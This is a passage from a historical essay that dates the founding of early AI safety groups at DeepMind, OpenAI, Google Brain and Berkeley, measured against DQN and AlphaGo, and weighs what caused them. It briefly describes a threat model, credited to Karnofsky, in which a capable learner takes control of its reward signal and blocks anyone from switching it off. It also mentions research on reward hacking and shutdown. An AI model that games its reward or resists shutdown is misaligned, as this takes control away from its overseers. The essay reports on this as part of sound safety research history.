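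There are signs of earlier activity. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, its researchers and DeepMind's had weekly meetings and monthly seminars on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Laurent Orseau spoke about his work on models of agents. The institute didn't say when the meetings began, but it wrote that it had "strengthened" the collaboration in 2016, which suggests some earlier contact. The weekly meetings mean that somebody at DeepMind was regularly spending time on safety, though not necessarily as their main job.

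The January 2017 date for OpenAI comes from an undated staff update that lists Paul Christiano among the former interns who had joined full-time. The update's web address contains the word "january". The year must be 2017, because OpenAI credited one new engineer in the update with work on Universe, which Bensinger listed among the new releases of December 2016.

OpenAI's two-person team may well be older than January 2017. Christiano and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's announcement of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on 21 June 2016, so Christiano had a role there within weeks of Dario Amodei's arrival in about July. A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute also describes Leike, before he moved to DeepMind, working on a joint project between OpenAI, DeepMind and the institute. The project studied what an agent should do when its reward signal becomes sparse or disappears because nobody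 is supervising it. The notice mentions a prize that Leike won at a conference in June 2016, so the project was running in the second half of that year. Somebody at OpenAI was therefore doing safety research with outsiders before January, and Amodei and Christiano are the obvious candidates. The table still gives January 2017 because Christiano's status before then is unclear.

### The intervals

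The next table gives the time from each of four milestones to each dated event, rounded to the nearest month. The milestones are the DQN preprint (19 December 2013), the DQN paper in *Nature* (26 February 2015), DeepMind's announcement of the AlphaGo paper in *Nature* (27 January 2016) and the last game against Lee Sedol (15 March 2016). Where only the month of an event is known, the count ends in the middle of that month.

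| Event | DQN preprint | DQN in *Nature* | AlphaGo in *Nature* | End of Lee Sedol match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: first paper | 29 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepMind: first hire, standing group and announcement (latest dates) | 35 | 21 | 10 | 8 |
| OpenAI and Google Brain: first paper | 30 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI: first hire | 31 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| OpenAI: standing group (latest date) | 37 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
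| OpenAI: announcement | 42 | 28 | 17 | 15 |
| Berkeley centre: first paper | 30 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Berkeley centre: announcement | 32 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| Berkeley centre: first hire and standing group | 36–48 | 22–34 | 11–23 | 10–22 |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out on 21 June 2016, about 30 months after the DQN preprint (19 December 2013) and 16 months after DQN appeared in *Nature* (26 February 2015). It came about 5 months after the AlphaGo announcement (27 January 2016) and 3 months after the last game in Seoul (15 March 2016).

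Business Insider's article on DeepMind's group also gives only maximum intervals, because the group was older than that. The article appeared 35 months and 6 days after the DQN preprint, one day short of 21 months after the *Nature* paper, two days short of 10 months after the AlphaGo announcement, and 8 months and 10 days after the match.

If OpenAI's standing group is dated to mid-January 2017, it appeared about 37 months after the DQN preprint, 23 after DQN's publication in *Nature*, 12 after the AlphaGo announcement and 10 after the match. The exact day is unknown, so these intervals could be off by up to two weeks, which is small compared with the six months between Amodei's arrival and the group's start.

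Google Brain has one row, which it shares with OpenAI, because its other three dates are unknown.

### How much the choices matter

The choice of milestone matters more for DQN than for AlphaGo. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared 30 months after the DQN preprint and 16 months after the DQN paper in *Nature*. The two AlphaGo milestones are 48 days apart.

The gap is longer for DeepMind's own staff, who knew of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui by 9 October 2015. Counting from that day, DeepMind's first safety paper came after nearly 8 months instead of 4. The staff must also have known about DQN before December 2013, but how long before is not on record.

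Which organisation came first depends on what counts as a beginning. It doesn't depend on the milestone, because changing the milestone adds the same number of months to every row. DeepMind was first to publish a paper, though only by three weeks over OpenAI and Google Brain. The Berkeley centre was first to make a public announcement, almost three months before DeepMind and more than nine before OpenAI. It was the last of those three to have a standing group, because it recruited after announcing itself.

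OpenAI's interval from the Lee Sedol match depends most on which event marks the group's start. Its first safety hire, in July 2016, came 4 months after the match, and its standing group formed up to 10 months after. Its first paper came 15 months after the match if the one on human preferences is counted as the first, and 3 months after otherwise. The Berkeley centre's first paper also appeared 3 months after the match, before the centre existed. Its earliest important paper after the launch was *The Off-Switch Game* in November 2016, 8 months after the match.

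Public announcements are also easy to date too late. In November 2017, TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), recorded a few months earlier, introduced Amodei as "Team Lead for Safety Research at OpenAI". Dating the announcement from that page alone would put it 47 months after the DQN preprint instead of 42.

Under a looser definition, which counts the founders' concern about safety as the beginning, some groups began before DQN or AlphaGo. Shane Legg warned about AI in 2011, two to three years before the DQN preprint and more than four years before AlphaGo's paper. Google promised an ethics board for DeepMind one month after the preprint and two years before the AlphaGo announcement. Stuart Russell spoke with GiveWell two months after the preprint and 23 months before AlphaGo. Sam Altman sent his email about making safety a requirement at OpenAI 18 months after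 the preprint, four months after DQN appeared in *Nature* and seven months before AlphaGo.

By this measure, DeepMind, OpenAI and Russell's circle at Berkeley all began before AlphaGo, and DeepMind began before DQN. But concern has no clear starting date. Legg's thesis, for example, would move DeepMind's beginning back to 2008. Many people also worry about a problem for years without working on it, so concern is useful evidence about motives but a poor way to date the start of a research group.

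### What holds under every choice

Every paper, hire, group and announcement almost certainly came after the DQN preprint. The dated events all came at least 29 months after the preprint and 15 months after the *Nature* paper. Even if DeepMind had hired a safety researcher without announcing it as soon as Google bought the company, that would have been about a month after the preprint. Unless DeepMind had safety researchers it never mentioned, the interval from DQN is more than a year, whichever of the two papers one counts from.

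All the dated events also came after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, but this order is less certain because the earliest possible date of DeepMind's first hire is unknown. Orseau published a safety paper about eleven weeks after the match. If safety was already his main job in January 2016, DeepMind's first hire came before the match and perhaps before the AlphaGo announcement. The evidence that hires and standing groups came after AlphaGo is strong for OpenAI and Berkeley but makes this only probable for DeepMind.

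By the end of January 2017 at the latest, each of the two laboratories had at least two people working mainly on safety. The groups therefore appeared at most a little over 37 months after the DQN preprint and a little over 12 months after AlphaGo's *Nature* announcement.

The first papers all appeared in June 2016. Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) announced the paper by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on 8 June, a week after MIRI's notice. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed on 21 June, and the Berkeley paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared the same month. This clustering in the table depends on a generous definition of a first paper. Under the stricter definitions above, the dates spread over a year.

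The four entries for June 2016 are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from only three papers, because Google Brain and OpenAI share one, and the people who wrote them knew one another's work. Amodei and colleagues cited the Berkeley paper and the one by Orseau and Armstrong, both weeks old at most. They also cited Berkeley work that applied the Berkeley paper's idea to shutting an agent down, five months before *The Off-Switch Game* came out. Christiano linked Berkeley and OpenAI, and Leike remained a research associate in Oxford after he joined DeepMind.

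Because of these links, the organisations did not start independently. If Christiano had taken a job elsewhere in 2016, OpenAI's standing group would have started later, and perhaps so would DeepMind's joint work with OpenAI. Four starts within a few months are therefore weaker evidence of a common trigger than they would be if the organisations had decided separately.

The early citation of the shutdown work points to another limit of the intervals, which is that research starts before it is published, and for most of these papers nobody has recorded when. The real interval from AlphaGo to the start of the research is therefore shorter than the table suggests. Research for a paper that came out eleven weeks after the match may well have begun before the match.

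### Two people and a funded centre

This section gives one date for each organisation's standing group, though the groups ranged from two colleagues to a university centre with a five-year grant. In January 2017 OpenAI's team was two people in a staff of 45. DeepMind had at least three safety researchers and probably a fourth, Orseau. The Berkeley centre had no known full-time researcher of its own, but eight professors gave it part of their time and it received about $1.1 million a year from Open Philanthropy.

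If a standing group needs three people instead of two, DeepMind's date stays at November 2016, because three recruits arrived together. OpenAI's moves to about August 2017, when the third member whom Amodei mentioned to Wiblin was due. The interval from AlphaGo's *Nature* announcement then grows from 12 months to about 19 for OpenAI and remains at 10 for DeepMind. The gap between the two laboratories grows from two months at most to about nine.

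Measured in months of work, DeepMind and OpenAI may have done about the same amount of full-time safety work in 2016. DeepMind had more people, but OpenAI started earlier. Amodei worked at OpenAI for about six months of that year, although he spent some of that time on other projects. Krakovna wrote that she had "just joined" DeepMind in November. If she, Leike and Ortega all arrived that month, they did about four to six months of work between them before the end of the year. This count leaves out Orseau and Christiano, whose share of time on safety is unknown.

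At the beginning of 2017, only five people at the two laboratories are known to have had safety as their main job: Krakovna, Leike, Ortega, Amodei and Christiano. Orseau may have been a sixth. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had about 24 people, including research associates, support staff and researchers on subjects other than AI. Google reported that Google Brain hosted 46 student interns in 2016 and had 27 papers accepted at the leading machine learning conferences that year.

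The groups were so small that one person's choice of job can move a date by months. OpenAI's first hire dates to July 2016 because that is when Amodei moved there from Google, and Google Brain may have no standing group partly because he left. An interval of 4 months instead of 10 may therefore depend more on when one researcher changed employers than on how fast an organisation reacted to a milestone.

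### Records that would narrow the ranges

Most of the uncertainty could be removed by a few employment records that the organisations presumably still have.

The most useful dates for DeepMind would be when safety became Orseau's main job, if it ever did, and the start date of anyone who worked with him. These would replace the limit of 25 November 2016 with actual dates for the first hire and the standing group, and show whether either came before the Lee Sedol match. The date of the first weekly meeting with Oxford would also show when DeepMind began to give safety regular time.

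For OpenAI, the record of Christiano's internship is missing. If the internship overlapped with Amodei's first weeks and Christiano worked mainly on safety, the standing group began in about July 2016, 4 months after the match instead of 10. The signature on the June announcement makes an overlap likely. OpenAI could also say when Amodei started spending most of his time on safety.

Berkeley's standing group formed 10 to 22 months after the match. The range is a full year because the centre's staff list gives only the year for its early recruits. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student, probably arrived in the second half of 2017, because Berkeley's academic year starts in August, but Karthika Mohan, a postdoctoral researcher, could have started in any month. If the part-time professors count as members, however, the standing group dates from the launch in August 2016.

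Secondary chronologies are a poor substitute for these records. Timelines dates "AI Safety Gridworlds" to 5 March 2017, eight months before the paper came out. It also spreads Open Philanthropy's grant to the Berkeley centre over two years instead of five, which would make the centre's annual funding look more than twice as high. Neither mistake changes the tables here, but an eight-month error in a founding date would be larger than most of the intervals between AlphaGo and the groups' founding.

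Settling the question for Google Brain would require a different kind of record, such as an internal list of teams from 2016 and 2017, or an account from Dan Mané, the third Brain author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", of what he did after the paper. A list without a safety team would change the answer from "perhaps never" to "never", while one that included a safety team would add three new dates and probably change the ranking of the organisations.

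## Did DQN and AlphaGo cause the groups to form?

DQN probably helped cause the groups to form. It was one of several deep learning results that led researchers to take the prospect of far more capable AI seriously and gave them something to experiment on. The case for AlphaGo is weaker because, when DeepMind announced it in January 2016, OpenAI already existed and most of the people who would form the groups already cared about safety. AlphaGo may have led some of them to form sooner, but there is little direct evidence for this.

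### The argument that they did

The argument for a causal link is that DQN and AlphaGo convinced researchers that deep reinforcement learning could lead to general AI. DQN learned dozens of games with one method, and AlphaGo won at Go, which experts had expected computers to keep losing for another ten years. Some researchers began to worry about what a general AI might do and moved into safety research, and once a laboratory employed a few of them, it had a safety group.

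The middle of this causal argument can be wrong even if the beginning is right. If the researchers already cared about safety before DQN and AlphaGo, the programs did not cause their interest. And if a laboratory would have hired other people to do the same work, the programs affected who was in its safety group but not whether the group existed.

Jan Leike, one of DeepMind's three recruits of November 2016, provides the best evidence for the argument. In December 2019 he told the Future of Life Institute about his doctorate. He had written it under Marcus Hutter on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI predicts what will happen next by running every possible computer program at once and taking a weighted average of their predictions. It then searches through every sequence of actions for the best one. Leike had chosen such an abstract subject because nobody could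 tell in 2012 which methods would lead to AGI, and he wanted results that would hold whichever methods did.

Then he saw "a whole bunch of evidence that deep reinforcement learning is viable", and gave DQN's *Nature* paper and AlphaGo as examples. His mathematical training didn't help much with the new agents, because there was little theory of deep reinforcement learning, and what there was implied that it shouldn't work. Even an estimator much simpler than a neural network can fail on a problem with only two situations. But the agents existed, so he could run experiments on them and make gradual progress.

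Leike's account is strong evidence that DQN and AlphaGo changed researchers' minds about deep reinforcement learning. The programs also changed how he studied AGI safety, but his account does not show that they drew him into the field, because he had been interested in it since about 2012, after reading about it online. The interviewer had also asked him about his move from theory to experiments, which would naturally have led him to talk about what made experiments attractive.

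Leike might have joined DeepMind without DQN and AlphaGo. In 2016 he published a theoretical paper with Hutter, Tor Lattimore and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau, which won a best student paper award, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. So before he joined the company, he had already worked with Orseau, the first person there known to have written a safety paper, on the kind of theory he was leaving behind.

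The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers more general support. Amodei and his five co-authors wrote that recent advances in areas such as video games and Go had brought excitement about AI's benefits and several concerns, including the long-term effects of powerful systems. But researchers use introductions to persuade colleagues that a subject matters, so this one is poor evidence of why the six took up safety.

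Later in the paper, Amodei and colleagues suggested a possible reason why researchers had studied reward hacking and side effects so little. They thought that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated before it could hack its reward in a dangerous way, and that side effects were much more likely in a complex environment. If they were right, agents like DQN helped to cause safety research by making its problems real enough to study.

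### What other researchers have said about their motives

Dario Amodei credits an earlier program, AlexNet. In an interview in The Singju Post's *The AI Tsunami Is Here*, he said he was working on biology when early results around AlexNet persuaded him that AI was "actually starting to work". The interview is probably from 2026, since he places AlexNet almost 15 years in the past. He joined Baidu in November 2014, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), and was struck by how smoothly speech recognition improved there as the models grew. AlexNet and the speech recognisers learned from labelled examples and did not use reinforcement learning.

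Amodei came to reinforcement learning later. In August 2016, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), he said he had become particularly interested in it "in the last year". That would be after DQN's *Nature* paper, with AlphaGo's announcement in the middle of the period. But the uses he mentioned were physical ones, such as robots and data centres. He brought up AlphaGo as an example of a system with a simple objective, winning as many games as possible.

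Amodei was involved in safety before he joined Google, although Big Technology reports that he became interested in it there. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he sat on the panel that reviewed proposals for the institute's 2015 safety grants, and he argued for 11 proposals in the first round. He spent ten months at Google before joining OpenAI in about July 2016, so he must have arrived at Google around September 2015. The chosen projects were running by about October, so he did most of the reviewing while he was still at Baidu. His interest in safety therefore predates AlphaGo's announcement by at least several months.

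Victoria Krakovna doesn't mention DQN or AlphaGo in *Victoria Krakovna*, the Future of Life Institute's short profile of her. She says she became convinced of the importance of AI safety as a graduate student, through the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning that grew up around blogs such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's. That led her to help found the institute, and meeting AI researchers at its events turned her thesis towards machine learning. So she cared about safety before she took up machine learning more seriously, which is the opposite of the order we would expect if DQN and AlphaGo had drawn her to safety.

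In 2011, Shane Legg called AI his greatest fear for the century, and Stuart Russell was discussing the risks of superintelligence in February 2014. Legg co-founded DeepMind, which built both DQN and AlphaGo, and he believed that human-level AI was possible and dangerous before DQN existed. That belief could explain both why DeepMind pursued general game-playing agents and why it later had a safety team, so the causation may have partly run the other way.

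Paul Christiano's safety essays and his Future of Life Institute grant, presumably from the 2015 competition, also suggest an early interest. Olah complained about speculative discussion when he announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Amodei made a similar complaint to Wiblin a year later. Amodei said that machine-learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, and that he wanted to show them research that did not feed such fears. Both men were reacting to a debate that had become loud in 2014 and 2015, and their paper would have had less purpose without it.

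AlphaGo did not convince everyone, even in 2016. One of Anthropic's founders, probably Tom Brown, recalls asking all his advisers that year how he could help with AI safety (Coconote, *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, a machine transcript of the founders' conversation). Some said he would need to be extremely good at decision theory, others doubted that any dramatic AI was coming, and only a few encouraged him.

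These are mostly memories, and people tend to explain their careers in ways that fit what happened next. The researchers were also answering different questions. An interviewer asked Krakovna how she got started in the field, which invites an answer about values, while Leike was explaining a change of method.

### The book, the conference and the grants

Another explanation is that a run of events in 2014 and 2015 made AI safety respectable and brought in money. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, himself an influential person, left the fullest account of how these events changed someone's mind. He summarised the change on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and described it at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

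In 2012 Karnofsky had published a long criticism of MIRI. He thought future AI would probably work as a tool, like a route planner that suggests a road and leaves the driving to a person, rather than as an agent that pursues goals by itself. He also reasoned that if MIRI's warnings were sound, some experts would have endorsed them, and he took their silence as a sign that they knew of a strong counterargument.

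He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Those people's colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have particular reasons for dismissing the risks. In January 2014 he and his own colleagues started a brief investigation. By June he guessed that the quiet reflected a "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

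Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014, and Karnofsky called the book and its reception his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed it beforehand, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received a lot of praise. Russell agreed there was a value alignment problem, and Karnofsky's friends in machine learning gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

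He then paused the investigation to wait for the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Reports from it persuaded him that the strong counterargument did not exist. An open letter followed, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, most of which funded the grant competition that Amodei helped judge. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The competition funded 37 projects, including a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016.

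Open Philanthropy was cautious about what the grants had achieved. It noted that eight went to people who might well have done similar work anyway. These people were part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some applicants were describing their existing research as safety research. The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Grants of that size could help researchers who were already interested, but they could not have created a standing group.

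DQN was a lesser influence on Karnofsky. He had known that agents might in principle be easier to build than tools, but he thought this unlikely until he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning and saw the excitement around them. A reinforcement learning system acts to collect reward, so it is an agent from the start. Karnofsky's 2016 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* used DeepMind's Atari player to explain the danger. The player can only press a game controller's buttons, but a much better learner with access to the outside world might find that the surest way to a high score was to take control of its reward signal and prevent anyone from switching it off.

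*Superintelligence* and the DQN preprint appeared within about a year of each other, so their effects are hard to separate by date. DQN did not inspire the book, because Bostrom must have written most of it before he could have read the preprint. But AI researchers received the book much better than MIRI's similar arguments, and clearer writing may be only part of the reason. A warning about powerful AI is easier to take seriously when AI is visibly improving. Deep learning could therefore have helped to cause the groups by making researchers more receptive to Bostrom's book, and those who credit the book would not necessarily notice this.

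### How long the preparations took

The first safety papers came only about five months after AlphaGo's announcement, so whether AlphaGo could have prompted them depends partly on how long such work takes to arrange. The records include a few examples of this.

| What happened | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's first investigation led to the Berkeley grant | January 2014 | August 2016 | About 31 months |
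| The founders' first emails led to OpenAI's announcement | May 2015 | December 2015 | 6½ months |
| The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals led to working projects | First half of 2015 | About October 2015 | 3 to 9 months |
| OpenAI opened, then made its first safety hire | December 2015 | July 2016 | About 7 months |
| Open Philanthropy announced AI risk as a priority, then made the Berkeley grant | May 2016 | August 2016 | Nearly 4 months |

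AlphaGo is a less likely cause for OpenAI than for the other groups, because Altman proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, before AlphaGo's private match against Fan Hui. DQN may have mattered more. Altman and, according to Big Technology, Musk both wanted a competitor to Google, which owned DeepMind, so DeepMind's successes strengthened their motive. DQN could therefore have contributed to OpenAI's founding, and so to its safety team, without persuading any researcher to work on safety.

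Amodei's move to OpenAI also began in 2015. He went to the dinner in Menlo Park that summer and considered joining, but he was unsure about the new organisation and chose Google. One of the Anthropic founders, who must be his sister Daniela, says in the Coconote transcript that she had worked for Greg Brockman at the payments company Stripe. When Brockman was starting OpenAI, she told him that Dario was the smartest person she knew. Amodei joined in July 2016, but the discussions about recruiting him had begun before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo.

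AlphaGo's influence on the papers of June 2016 is harder to judge. Conferences take time to referee papers, so Orseau and Stuart Armstrong probably finished most of their work before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was still changing after January, since it cites the AlphaGo paper. In the Coconote transcript, a founder who had been a journalist recalls trying to interview Amodei at a conference in 2015, and Amodei answers that he thinks he was writing the paper when he was at Google. If Amodei meant that he was writing it at the time of that conference, he started before DeepMind's announcement, but his remark is too vague to be sure.

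Of these events, AlphaGo could most easily have hurried Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky (2016) announced the decision in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 6 May, less than two months after the match in Seoul. In the preceding couple of months, he and his colleagues had asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoken with 25, looking especially for sceptics. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. These conversations took place during or just after the match, so it would be surprising if nobody mentioned it. But Karnofsky already believed by early 2015 that the risk was real, and he changed his mind during 2015 about how soon AI might transform society, so the match could only have strengthened a view he already held.

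The decision directly affected Berkeley. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the grant, the Future of Life Institute helped win Karnofsky over, which led to the money for Russell's centre. Karnofsky mostly agrees in his own account, though he gives more credit to *Superintelligence*. Russell had also helped persuade Karnofsky, since his agreement with Bostrom was one of the things that had surprised Karnofsky in 2014.

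Open Philanthropy's funding does not explain why the other groups formed. Its grant to OpenAI came in March 2017, when the safety team already had two members, and Google funded DeepMind and Google Brain.

### Something to experiment on

A more practical explanation is that safety research became a job for machine-learning researchers once they could do it with their usual tools. By 2016 a researcher worried about badly specified goals could train an agent in a few days and watch it go wrong. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and Leike said he left theory partly because working agents existed.

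Amodei preferred problems he could already test, and told Wiblin that long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), he believed the most valuable safety research could proceed like any other machine learning research. That made it possible for a safety group to work inside an ordinary laboratory, using the same software as its colleagues and publishing at the same conferences.

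In this explanation, DQN played a larger part than AlphaGo. The human-preferences experiments of 2017 used seven Atari games from the DQN preprint, and one of the two agents in DeepMind's gridworld tests was an improved DQN. According to Amodei, OpenAI's Universe was also an attempt to go further than DeepMind had with Atari. AlphaGo was much less useful to safety researchers. Its reward was the result of the game, which is exactly what its designers wanted, so it was a poor example of an agent pursuing the wrong goal. In the Wiblin interview, Amodei used Go as an example of a task whose goal is easy to check, unlike holding a good conversation.

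The tools cannot be the whole explanation, though. Thousands of researchers could have run these experiments after 2013, but by the end of 2016 only a handful did safety work as their main job. Nearly all of them had become interested in safety for other reasons. The tools also don't explain the Berkeley centre, whose early papers used no deep networks.

### Four organisations, but not four independent cases

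Four organisations started safety work within about a year of AlphaGo's announcement, but because they were linked, this is weaker evidence of a common trigger than it looks. Suppose each had a one in five chance (an invented figure) of starting that year for reasons unrelated to AlphaGo. If they decided independently, the chance of all four starting by coincidence would be one in 625. If one decision led all four to start, the chance would be one in five, and coincidence would be a good explanation.

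The four had many connections.

| Connection | People | Work or money |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and OpenAI | Amodei moved from one to the other; John Schulman of OpenAI wrote with the Brain researchers | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| OpenAI and Berkeley | Christiano had been a doctoral student at Berkeley; Pieter Abbeel worked at both | Open Philanthropy funded both |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | Christiano, Amodei and Leike | The human-preferences paper; an earlier project with Oxford |
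| DeepMind and the Oxford institute | Leike, Orseau and Armstrong | *Safely Interruptible Agents*; weekly meetings |
| Future of Life Institute and DeepMind | Krakovna | None known |
| Future of Life Institute and OpenAI | Musk funded both; Amodei judged the institute's grants | A grant to Christiano |
| Future of Life Institute and Berkeley | Russell | About $340,000 for his research |

Open Philanthropy had ties to safety researchers besides its grants. By spring 2017, three of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were advising it: Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt. Karnofsky had added a link to the paper to his account of the cause on 24 June 2016, three days after it came out. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, had previously helped to run the Future of Life Institute's competition, worked at the Oxford institute and been a research associate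 at MIRI.

Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI, but on a smaller scale at first. It gave $500,000 in 2016 despite what its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* calls "strong reservations" about the research. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other kinds of safety research. Its grant to Berkeley that year was about eleven times as large, so Open Philanthropy, the main new funder, was encouraging the move from the older institutes towards universities and laboratories.

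The researchers also met one another, so an idea from one place could reach the others within weeks. In May and June 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI held a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, with more than fifty people from 25 institutions. At one of the Future of Humanity Institute's joint seminars with DeepMind, Owain Evans of Oxford led a discussion of the Berkeley paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

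Counting two clusters is more realistic than counting four cases, because Amodei, Christiano and their co-authors linked Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley in California, while DeepMind's closest partner was Oxford. With the same invented figure, two independent clusters would both start by coincidence one time in 25. That would still be some evidence of a common trigger, but the Future of Life Institute had ties to both clusters, and its conference could have been the trigger as easily as AlphaGo.

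### What caused the groups and what set their dates

An organisation's reasons for having a safety group can be quite different from the reasons the group started when it did. At OpenAI, the founders wanted safety in the plan from June 2015 and Amodei wanted to do the research, but the date of the first hire depended on when he had had enough of Google. At Berkeley, Russell's ideas were in place by 2014, but the launch date depended on when Open Philanthropy was ready to pay. At Google Brain, two colleagues with adjacent desks wanted to write down the open problems, and the delay came partly from the time Olah spent winning over 20 others.

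If Lee Sedol had beaten AlphaGo 4–1, most of the groups would probably still have formed by the end of 2017. OpenAI would have existed anyway, with an offer open to Amodei. Orseau and Armstrong's paper was probably finished or nearly finished. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have had one fewer example in its introduction. Open Philanthropy might have moved more slowly, which could have delayed the Berkeley centre by some months, and Leike might have taken longer to give up theory.

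Without DQN, more would have changed. Amodei could still have come to safety through his brittle speech recognisers, and Krakovna and Russell through their long-term concerns. But early safety research would have had fewer agents to study, and might have focused more on errors in classifying photographs and recognising accents. Without the deep learning boom that began with AlexNet, OpenAI would probably not have existed, Amodei might have stayed in biology, and safety research might have been left to theorists for much longer.

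AlphaGo is more likely to have influenced when the safety group formed at DeepMind than at the other organisations. Before the company existed, Legg had proposed waiting until an AI team made serious progress before concentrating on safety. AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player by October 2015, and thirteen months later DeepMind had a small safety team with three new members. If Legg was following his old plan, that victory may have been the progress he was waiting for. But DQN would have been an earlier candidate, and DeepMind is not known to have hired any safety researchers in the two years after it.
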